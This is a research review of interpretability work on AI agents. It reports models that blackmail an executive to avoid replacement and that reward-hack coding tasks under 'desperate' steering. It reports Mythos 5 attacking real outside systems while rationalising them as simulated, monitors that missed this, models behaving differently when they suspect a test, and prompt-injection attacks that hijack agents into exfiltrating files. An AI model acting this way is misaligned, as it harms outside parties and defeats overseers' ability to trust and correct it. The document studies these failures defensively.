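In the second experiment, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from messages that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Unlike in Google DeepMind's test, nobody told the model to stop. The experiment measured whether the model would use blackmail to prevent its replacement.

For the blackmail test, Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it did not blackmail anyone. Without steering, the snapshot resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives this as the rate across a set of scenarios, but the paper gives it for a single scenario. The table compares that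 scenario with the list-summing task at a steering strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Reward hacking in the list-summing task | Blackmail in the replacement scenario |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 100% | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 100% | 66% |

The same vectors were also active in less contrived work. In a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became more active and the "happy" vector less active as the model noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had tasks to finish. During training on computer tasks, the "frustrated" vector became active when an interface didn't respond as expected. These observations come from selected transcripts, without interventions, but they suggest that ordinary setbacks activate the vectors.

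### A state the model rebuilds as it reads

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at each token, which need not be the agent's, rather than desperation building up inside the agent as it fails. This finding matters more for understanding agents than the steering rates do. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first spiked on an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. It was active on the assistant's own reasoning only later.

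They tested this separation with eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply. For instance, a user might be terrified while the assistant should stay calm. Activity at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to activity just before the reply (r = 0.11). Activity just before the reply predicted the emotions active during the reply better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The model also used similar vectors for the user, the assistant and two characters called Person 1 and Person 2, so there was no sign of a special store for the assistant's own emotions.

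Sofroniew and colleagues also searched directly for a lasting state. They trained a linear probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, including in dialogues where the character hid the emotion or discussed a neutral topic without expressing it. The probe was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% for unexpressed ones, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

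Attention is a simpler way to maintain continuity. When the model writes its next step, its attention heads can retrieve information from the failed tests and its own earlier comments, and later layers can use this to compute a "desperate" activation again. The agent may then seem to have been desperate for an hour, although the model has produced similar activations many separate times. Sofroniew and colleagues propose this as a likely explanation, but they have not traced the heads that would do it.

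The behavioural studies support the idea that the context can carry such tendencies. In Menon and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini wrote the trajectory that led other models to drift, so those models can only have picked up the drift by reading it. Soligo and colleagues retrained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, which reduced the share of highly frustrated replies in normal conversations from 35% to 0.3%. When they made the retrained model continue an extremely frustrated reply, however, 38% of its continuations were highly frustrated.

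Visible frustration can also fade when the topic changes. When Jhaveri and colleagues ended their conversations with a neutral turn, Gemma's visible frustration fell almost to zero, but its scores on a questionnaire about negative emotions remained elevated. This is consistent with a model that expresses little frustration when the current text doesn't prompt it, but can still draw on the earlier rejections when asked.

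If this account is right, an agent's harness can change the agent's apparent emotional state by editing its history. Compaction that removes the record of failed attempts should make the "desperate" vector less active at the next step, even if the task is just as hard. A researcher could test the role of the text by steering an agent for one turn, then switching the steering off and recomputing all activations from the transcript. Any remaining effect would have to come from what the agent wrote or did during the steered turn, so replacing that turn with an unsteered one should remove the effect.

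### What steering towards desperation changes

The most direct reading of these results is that the "desperate" vector helps cause an agent to persist. It became more active after failures, and changing it altered what the model did next. Negative steering, which subtracts the vector, eliminated blackmail in a scenario where it otherwise occurred 22% of the time. This suggests that the model's natural activity along the vector contributed to the behaviour. However, subtracting too much can push the model into an unusually composed state instead of just cancelling the rise in activity.

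The evidence from unsteered runs is weaker. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario and ran each 50 times. Versions with more "desperate" activity tended to produce more blackmail, but a more threatening prompt could raise both without one causing the other.

Jhaveri and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma. After they adjusted for the number of rejections, a one-standard-deviation rise in their desperation probe increased the log-odds of misbehaviour by 0.27, which would turn a 50% chance into about 57%. Visible frustration in the reply didn't predict misbehaviour, so the probe added information that the text lacked. But steering towards desperation lowered the rate of misbehaviour by 4.0 percentage points, about as much as steering in a random direction did (4.2 points). This doesn't support a causal role for desperation in Gemma, but it doesn't refute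 the earlier result either, because the steering was weak and Gemma may differ from Claude.

Strong steering might also disrupt the model's judgement in general and so make misconduct more likely. Some results fit this explanation. At a strength of 0.1, the "angry" vector led the model to expose the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Strong suppression of "calm" often had the same result. But the direction of steering clearly mattered too, because general disruption can't easily explain why "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects at half that strength, or why adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. A better test of the vector's natural role would measure how much its activation rises after a real failure and steer by that amount.

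The vectors might instead push the model towards a style of writing, since they come from stories about emotional characters. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025) identifies neurons and attention heads that control emotional expression, and adjusting them produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of test cases. But a change of wording alone doesn't explain the reward hacking, because in the list-summing example, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat while its reasoning remained calm and methodical. Soligo and colleagues' retraining of Gemma also suggests that frustration isn't only a matter of phrasing. Training only the layers from 40 onwards barely reduced the frustration, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training every layer.

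A broader version of this reading is more convincing. The model learned from human writing what desperate people do as well as how they talk, and the vector makes it choose actions that a desperate character might take. Sofroniew and colleagues hold a similar view, which is compatible with the vector being a cause. This reading also explains why steering affects much more than persistence. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, and steering towards "desperate" made it harsher.

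A character under pressure doesn't always keep trying. Gemma sometimes gave up as its frustration grew and sometimes opened the answer key, so such a state may change how an agent responds to failure without making it more persistent overall. The impossible coding tasks can't test this, because the model can pass them only by cheating. A task that becomes solvable after, say, the eighth attempt would be more informative. If steering towards "desperate" increases persistence, the agent should make more honest attempts before it stops. If steering mainly makes the agent act like a desperate character, it should cheat and give up more often, even though more honest attempts would have worked.

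## What an agent registers but does not say

Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it cheat on a coding task while its written reasoning stayed calm, so someone reading only the reasoning would have missed the cause. Investigators of real misconduct by agents face the same problem. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, and said the models seemed to believe these systems were part of a simulation. It had inferred this belief from what the models wrote. Anthropic revised its explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards calling the internet simulated.

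### Why written reasoning is an incomplete record

Each run of the network adds only one token to a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, but attention heads at later positions can also draw on the activations that produced that token. A judgement formed at one step can therefore affect a later step without appearing in the text.

What an agent leaves out of its text is hard to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed a security incident with several recent models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In the runs where a model attacked, it raised the possibility of real harm between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. In the other attacking runs, the model may never have represented that possibility, or it may have represented it and written about something else,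 and the text would look the same in both cases.

The reasoning an agent does write down can also mislead. Anthropic used the three main incidents to test monitors that read agents' reasoning, and the monitors missed the most serious incident. The agent had argued that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can look beyond the text a model writes by estimating which words an activation makes it likely to say. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a middle-layer activation by W_U, the matrix that normally converts the final activation into a score for every token. This assumes that the middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates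 the activation into the last layer's coordinates before multiplying it by W_U.

The translation comes from measuring influence. If one entry of the activation at layer l and position t changes slightly, the final activations at position t and every later position t′ shift slightly too. The Jacobian matrix ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,ₜ lists how much each final entry shifts for each entry of the earlier activation. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over starting positions, later positions and a thousand prompts:

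Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,ₜ]

They can then apply the averaged matrix to any activation from that layer:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers read the highest-ranked ones.

Suppose activations have two entries and the vocabulary has two words. At the last layer, the first entry is the score for "real" and the second is the score for "fake", but the layers between the middle layer and the last swap the two entries. For a middle-layer activation of (3, 1), the logit lens gives "real" a score of 3 and "fake" a score of 1. The Jacobian is the matrix that swaps the entries, so the J-lens gives "real" a score of 1 and "fake" a score of 3. Without the rescaling, "fake" gets a probability of 0.88.

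The averaging matters because a representation can have an unusual effect in one prompt. If a user asks for the opposite of "hot", a representation of heat makes the model more likely to say "cold". Averaging over many prompts mostly removes such effects and leaves the representation's general tendency to make the model mention heat.

The lens can find words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "halfway" and "done" ranked highly. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens found "secretly" and "trick". The researchers already knew what this model would do, which made it easier to see that those words were significant.

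Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to change the model's activations. The lens has a direction for each token at each layer, and they could swap an activation's components along two of these directions while leaving the rest unchanged. They use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can describe. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The model therefore seems to use these representations in its reasoning, although this doesn't show that every word the lens finds affects the next action.

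The basic version of the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next token. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, so a word's absence from the output is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. A word's presence can also be ambiguous. "Real" might rank highly because the model has concluded that a server is real, because it doubts this, or because it is processing a sentence about whether the server is real.

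Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the J-lens called the J++ lens. The J-lens averages Jacobians from all starting positions with equal weight, although some are very noisy. The J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and learns how to weight the clusters. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor results. The J++ lens also traces influence backwards through the network differently and filters out spurious words. It was more reliable than the J-lens at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

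### Natural language autoencoders

A word such as "fake" leaves open what is fake and whether the model is sure. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce a paragraph instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer V receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor R receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the recovered activation close to the original, which in simplified form means reducing

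‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This method resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph in place of the list of features. Because the description is made of discrete words, the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through it to the verbalizer, so the researchers train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. By their measurements, the descriptions became more informative during training, even though training rewarded only reconstruction.

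A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose the verbalizer writes "calm" for the activation (3, 1) and "angry" for (−3, −1), and the reconstructor turns each word back into the exact activation. The error is zero, as it would be if both models swapped the two words. Both start as language models that use words in their ordinary senses, so such a swap is less likely, but still possible.

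An important mistake may also barely affect the reconstruction. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 100 and a component of 1 along a direction that separates real from simulated surroundings. If a description reverses this fact but gets everything else right, the reconstruction has a component of −1. The squared error is then 4, only 4% of the squared length, even though the description is wrong about what the researcher wanted to know.

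The verbalizer can also add plausible details. Its description of an activation from a payment page might include things that usually appear on payment pages, and training does little to remove them if they don't harm the reconstruction. Anthropic warns that NLAs can confabulate in this way.

A probe trained to detect reward hacking would be narrower than either method, but it would give a score that a monitoring system could act on. It would need training examples of both honest and dishonest solutions to the same kinds of task, or it might learn to recognise the task instead of the reward hacking. It would also need a very low false alarm rate, because serious cases are rare. Anthropic found four cases like its cybersecurity incidents in a search of about 481 million transcripts.

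### Mythos 5 on the real internet

All four incidents began in exercises in which an agent had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to the prompts, the agent had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages.

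Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Its reasoning described 72% of tool outputs as part of the simulation and did not address whether another 27% were real or simulated. It clearly treated only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. Anthropic then showed each output on its own to a separate copy of the model, which judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system.

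Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but the gap between 1% and 79% probably overstates its bias. Unlike the copies, the agent had read a prompt saying it had no internet access, which was a reason to doubt signs of the real internet. Anthropic also asked the copies directly whether each output came from a real system, whereas the agent was busy with its task.

Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged that they might peaked at about 88% shortly after the agent chose its plan. It fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the agent published the package, around action 1,400. The first compaction, which came before publication, lowered the share, and the second raised it to about 40%. The stated belief therefore seems to depend heavily on how the context describes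 the situation, much as the "desperate" vector depends on the current text.

When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. This suggests that the model's answers to people can understate its concerns, although Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large.

### Internal signs of doubt

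Anthropic next looked for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. It used NLAs and a simpler tool called the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a body of text.

| Tool | Text examined | Signal | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-lens | Sentences calling the surroundings simulated | Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" | 11.6% of token positions, against 8.2% in a matched control |
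| NLA | 234 actions whose reasoning called the surroundings simulated | A description saying that they were real | 44 actions (19%) |
| NLA | 2,430 answers claiming that the actions were harmless | A description of the model as rationalising | 103 answers (4%) |

An answer counted in the last row only if it showed the signal at ten or more tokens in at least three of five NLA attempts. For the middle row, Anthropic checked that the nearby text didn't use the word "real" or question whether the surroundings were real, since the NLA might otherwise have been repeating that text.

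One example shows why the 19% is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, and the NLA described the agent as having just confirmed that a real checkout page had loaded. "Real" could mean that the page was on the public internet, or that it worked and wasn't an error message or a placeholder. Researchers could test this by applying the same NLA to an agent in a true simulation. If "real" appeared about as often there, the word would be weak evidence of what Mythos 5 believed.

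Anthropic gives a harmless explanation for the third row as well. The model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and it would probably have continued the task afterwards. An NLA that described this as "building a justification for continuing" might simply be summarising the text.

A second incident provides a partial control. An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, had also broken into outside systems. Anthropic asked it whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 answers the model clearly said no but then continued the task, and NLAs showed a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of these. They showed no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But those answers contain no argument for continuing, so an NLA that merely summarised the text would show the same difference.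 A better control would use answers in which a model correctly argues that a simulated target is simulated.

The tools found signs of rationalisation at one point in the research model's original reasoning, but no hidden belief that its surroundings were real. Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 results inconclusive on their own and says they only weakly suggest a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it represented. Even if the readings are accurate, they come from decoding alone, and no intervention linked them to the agent's actions.

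### Changing what the agent reads

Anthropic got stronger evidence about causes by editing the transcripts and rerunning the models from the edited points. It added technical signs that the connection was real just before the point in the transcript where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them, the same as before.

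Mythos 5 behaved much the same whether or not it expressed doubts in writing, so there is little reason to think that unwritten doubts would have restrained it. Finding such doubts would help show whether its reasoning was honest, but might not help predict what it would do.

Clearer statements did change Mythos 5's behaviour. When the latest tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder from the user about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the context, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it.

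The other models responded to different information. When Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had originally backed away from a real company, it did so again in only 5.5% of reruns. It always backed away when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never did when the statement was that the internet was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while a notice prohibiting access reduced the share of reruns in which it engaged the target from about 69% to 23%. A detector of whether Opus 4.7 believed its surroundings were real would therefore have missed the more relevant belief, that it had permission to attack.

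### The target in AISI's replay

In AISI's incident, by contrast, the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August, AISI's researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

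Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the moment before the agent submitted the code. They compacted the run into a summary, as the harness did in the original test. They then added up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet, and let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

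With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the facts that made the attack wrong did not stop it in any observed run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in all but three of 25 runs.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear statement about the public internet stopped the original plan. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic put the statement in the latest tool output, while AISI put its edits in a long summary of earlier work. Anthropic's scope reminders also lost much of their effect after a few turns.

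Mythos 5's answers, like the probe on h₁ in the invented network, don't show that the model uses the information when it acts. Asking whether someone is real may even create the judgement, because it makes the model weigh evidence that it might never weigh while working on a task.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by applying the J-lens while the agent acts, with no question in the context. If words such as "real" and "person" became more prominent as the number of edits rose, the agent would have registered the facts without acting on them. If the words appeared only after a question, the agent would probably not have considered those facts during the attack. Researchers could then strengthen the representations of these words to test whether doing so stops the attack.

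Some evidence suggests that a model's answers and actions can share a cause. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved without interruption, and removing the representations that this training added largely reversed the improvement. Mythos 5 shows that good answers don't guarantee a similar improvement in behaviour.

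Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, probably because of a drive to complete its task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more invalid arguments than any other model they tested. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Some random mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion, so the pattern supports their explanation. However, their evidence comes only from the model's behaviour, written reasoning and answers, which don't show what it represented while it was attacking.

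Six of the seven models in this experiment, not only Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

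An agent's suspicions about its surroundings can make it behave worse or better. If it thinks its targets are simulated, it may attack because nobody would be hurt, so a test may overstate the danger. If it thinks someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better than it otherwise would, so the test may understate the danger.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both suspicions in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Opus 5 and 0% for Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate is weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

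Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues later asked what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. The difference doesn't measure unspoken awareness, because the model may not have considered the purpose until it was asked. The newer Anthropic models attacked less and showed much more awareness of being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had become better aligned or better at recognising tests.

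Changing a model's activations can help to answer this. In other alignment tests, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found "fake" and "fictional" with the J-lens. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model otherwise concealed, which is evidence that it had held back because it internally registered the test. The word "fake" fits either suspicion, but the effect of removing it fits awareness of being tested better. A model that attacked because it thought its victims were simulated should attack less without that belief. The same experiment on Mythos 5 could show which suspicion was at work there, depending on whether its attacks became more or less frequent.

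## How an agent tells who is speaking

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it assumed it had permission. Permission depends on who gives it. A user can authorise an agent to delete a file, but a web page the agent reads can't. The user's message and the web page's text reach the model in the same token sequence, so it has to work out whose words it is reading.

### Role labels and the authority they carry

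The role labels in the context are meant to settle this. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, study five roles:

| Role | Where the text comes from | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer | Follow it, even over the user |
| User | The person using the model | Follow it within the system's limits |
| Reasoning | The model's own chain of thought | Trust its conclusions and act on them |
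| Assistant | The model's replies | Treat it as its own earlier output |
| Tool | Web pages, files and command results | Use it as information and never obey it |

An attacker can't easily forge a label. Ye and colleagues explain that if someone types a label's text into a chat, the software can break it into ordinary tokens, which differ from the special tokens of a real label. The label is therefore good evidence of where text came from, provided the model relies on it.

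In a prompt injection, text with little authority gains the authority of a more trusted role. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains a hidden sentence telling the agent to upload a file of passwords. The sentence arrives under the tool label, so the agent should treat it as part of the page. If the agent uploads the file, it has treated the sentence as a request from its user.

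A model can resist such an attack by recognising that the sentence came from a tool, a defence that would work however the attacker phrased it. It can also recognise a familiar kind of attack, but this defence may fail when the wording is new. Ye and colleagues suspect that models mostly rely on the second defence, because human attackers who kept adapting their attacks succeeded almost every time against models from 2025 with near-perfect benchmark scores. Behaviour alone can't settle this, because a model that follows an instruction from a web page may have mistaken it for the user's, or may have identified its source correctly and followed it anyway.

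### A probe that can learn only the label

A probe could show which role the model assigns to a piece of text, but ordinary conversations are poor training data for one because each role's label comes with a distinctive style. Text labelled as a user message sounds like questions and requests, and text labelled as reasoning sounds like someone thinking through a problem. A probe trained on such data could score perfectly by detecting style alone.

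Ye and colleagues removed this confound by putting each of 250 passages of ordinary web text under all five labels equally often. A passage about a barbecue class, for instance, appears once as a system prompt, once as a user message, and so on. A probe that relied only on a passage's wording would therefore guess the label correctly one time in five. The probe can do better only by detecting how the label changes the activations of the words that follow it. Ye and colleagues excluded the activations of the label tokens themselves because including them would have made the task trivial.

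Position in the sequence could also have revealed the answer, because in many models the reply comes after a block of reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers added random filler of varying length before the passages.

For an activation h, the probe gives each role r a probability:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ exp(w_r′·h + b_r′)

The sum runs over all roles r′, and training fits a vector w_r and a number b_r for each. A text's reasoning score is the probability of the reasoning role, and its user score is the probability of the user role. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it worked on new web text and also on real conversations, which it had never seen in training.

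### Style against label

The researchers first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and GPT-OSS-20B. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's replies. With every label removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning had a reasoning score of 85% and a user score of only 2%.

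The probe had learned to detect the effect of labels, yet its score barely changed when the label was missing or contradicted the style. Ye and colleagues conclude that writing in the style of reasoning moves the activations in the same direction as the reasoning label, and further. They call this role confusion, meaning that the model represents text as coming from a role that the text only imitates.

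This example comes from one conversation, in a model that suits the method unusually well. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B separates all the roles clearly, while other models less often have a reasoning role that a linear probe can pick out. For a broader test, they measured how four models represented the users' messages in 200 conversations, first under the correct label and then under the tool label, as in a prompt injection.

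| Model | User score under user label | User score under tool label | Tool score under tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Style dominated in all four, but the label had some effect. Near 100%, a modest change in probability can mean a large change in odds. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probability that the text is a user's fell from 99.7% to 87.6%, which lowers the odds from about 330 to 1 to 7 to 1.

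Position can mislead a model in a similar way. Ye and colleagues inserted a correctly labelled system prompt 100 tokens into a scrambled, unlabelled conversation. The probe gave the system prompt a system score of about 5%, while the unlabelled words at the start scored close to 100%.

The scores could reflect what kind of text the model predicts, rather than whether it identifies the text as its own reasoning. A reasoning label makes reasoning more likely to come next, and so does a paragraph that already reads like reasoning. A direction that represents how likely reasoning is at that point would produce the same results in all three versions of the tomato conversation. To show that the direction concerns authority, researchers have to connect it to which instructions the model follows.

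### Role confusion and obedience

Ye and colleagues made this connection with 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B. The agent's task was to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates. Some templates attributed the command to a user, others attributed it to a tool, and some named no source.

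They measured the user score of the command's own words before the agent responded, then grouped the attempts by score. The attack success rate was 2% in the lowest-scoring group and rose almost steadily to 70% in the highest. Templates that claimed to quote the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score, so a false claim about the source was often enough to change how the model represented the command.

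A template that names the user might simply be a better attack, whatever the model represents. Ye and colleagues checked this with a regression that included both the user score and the role the template claimed:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × user score + 0.84 if it claims a user − 0.64 if it claims a tool

For templates that claim to quote a tool, raising the user score from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the predicted success rate from 10% to 27%, so the score helps predict success even when the claim is the same. At a fixed user score, claiming to quote the user still adds 0.84 compared with claiming to quote the assistant. Either the probe measures the model's view of the source imperfectly, or the claim also affects success in some other way.

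The scores also helped predict which instruction GPT-OSS-20B would follow when the system prompt conflicted with the user's instruction. Across 160 conflicts, the ratio of system score to user score gave an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. The method is less impressive as a detector of attacks. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt it for newer Qwen and Gemma models and obtained AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82.

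### Changing the words changes more than the role

Ye and colleagues also built an attack that exploits role confusion. It succeeded about 60% of the time against six models that almost completely resisted standard attacks. When they reworded the attack text but kept its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%, and the text's average score for the role it imitated fell from 79% to 29%.

This is good evidence that wording causes obedience, because only the wording changed. It is weaker evidence that wording does so by changing the role representation. Rewording a paragraph changes its vocabulary, its sentence structure and how much it resembles the model's training data. Any of these could affect whether the model complies, and the role score could change at the same time without contributing.

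The 1,000 hijacking attempts are a cleaner test, because the command stayed the same. In a comment posted as charlescye, Ye compares the design to an instrumental variable in economics, where a researcher who can't set a cause directly varies something that influences it. Here the templates vary the model's view of who is speaking. Compliance can't have caused the user score, because the score comes first. A hidden cause of both would have to respond to real labels, respond to false claims about the source, and influence compliance. Ye argues that anything that did all three would be the role itself or a part of it.

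The argument assumes that the templates affect compliance only through the role, but they could also make the command stand out from the article around it or look more like an instruction addressed to the agent. A real user label would probably strengthen a representation of "this is an instruction for me" too, so such a representation could meet all three of Ye's conditions. Whether to call it part of the role is partly a matter of definition, but the distinction affects how to fix the model. A model that misidentifies the source needs better information about where text came from, while one that identifies the source correctly and still treats the sentence as an instruction needs to learn to disregard it.

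### Editing the role representation directly

Changing the activations without changing the text would avoid these problems. If moving a command's representation from "tool" towards "user" makes the agent obey it, the wording can't be the cause. A convincing experiment needs the usual random control and also an edit already known to change compliance, to show that the method can detect an effect.

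Mogford tried this in June 2026 on GPT-OSS-20B, using 16 harmful requests and versions of Ye and colleagues' attack. Steering along the probe's direction changed the role score but hardly changed how often the attack worked. Steering along a direction built specifically to change compliance also had little effect, so the steering was too weak to provide evidence for or against the causal claim.

Patching had a larger effect, but not a specific one. When Mogford replaced the activations of the attack text with those of its reworded version, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. About 95% of the difference between the two versions' activations lay outside the probe's role directions, which Mogford took as a hint that the role score accompanies the attack's success without causing it. This is weak evidence, because a small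 part of a difference can control the action, as h₂ did in the invented network.

In reply, Ye agreed that the probe's directions measure the role representation after the fact and aren't the vector that causes it. Ye and colleagues had some good early results from steering, but these weren't robust.

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, had more success, but the results depended on the model. In GPT-OSS-20B, steering along the direction that separates user text from tool text changed how often planted instructions succeeded. Successful attacks also had higher user scores than failed ones at all 12 layers tested. In Qwen3-30B, the same kind of steering had no effect on attacks. Steering along a direction computed from cases where the model followed or resisted an injection did change its behaviour, so the method could have detected an effect.

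Ye and colleagues had found that style outweighs the label in four models, including Qwen3-30B, but they measured the link with attack success only in GPT-OSS-20B. A model can apparently represent tool text as user text without this determining what it obeys. Even in GPT-OSS-20B, Russinovich found that the probe usually scored the planted text as more like tool output than the genuine record beside it. An attack can therefore succeed even if its command looks no more like a user's words than the surrounding text does.

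Yu, Xing and colleagues (*Readable Before Actionable*, 2026) edited a related direction in Qwen2.5-7B. They compared user messages that asked the model to carry out a command with user messages that asked it to summarise a note containing the same command. Both kinds of message carry the user label, so the direction concerns whether a command is meant for the model more than who wrote it. A probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.92, even when the link between quotation marks and the right answer was reversed from its training data.

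They then took pairs of requests that called for different tools, such as a weather service and a calculator, and copied only the component along this direction from one to the other. At layers 8 to 16 the model never switched tools. At layers 18 to 22 it switched in 82% to 98% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% when they copied everything except that component.

This result is less relevant to roles than it first appears. Both requests in a pair are commands that the user wants the model to carry out, so they should have about the same value along a direction that represents only whether text is such a command. Copying the value from one to the other should then change almost nothing. But it changed which tool the model chose, so the direction must also carry information about which tool to use, at least in the later layers. Yu and colleagues accept that the pairs don't differ in role alone.

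Their tests on attacks are more informative. Steering against the role direction reduced the attack success rate from 46% to 26% on simple tasks. The same steering had little effect on a set of Slack tasks in AgentDojo, a realistic benchmark in which agents handle messages and files that contain planted instructions. The rate there stayed close to the original 34.6%. Steering with a direction computed from hijacked and unhijacked runs on the same kind of task reduced it to 21.2%.

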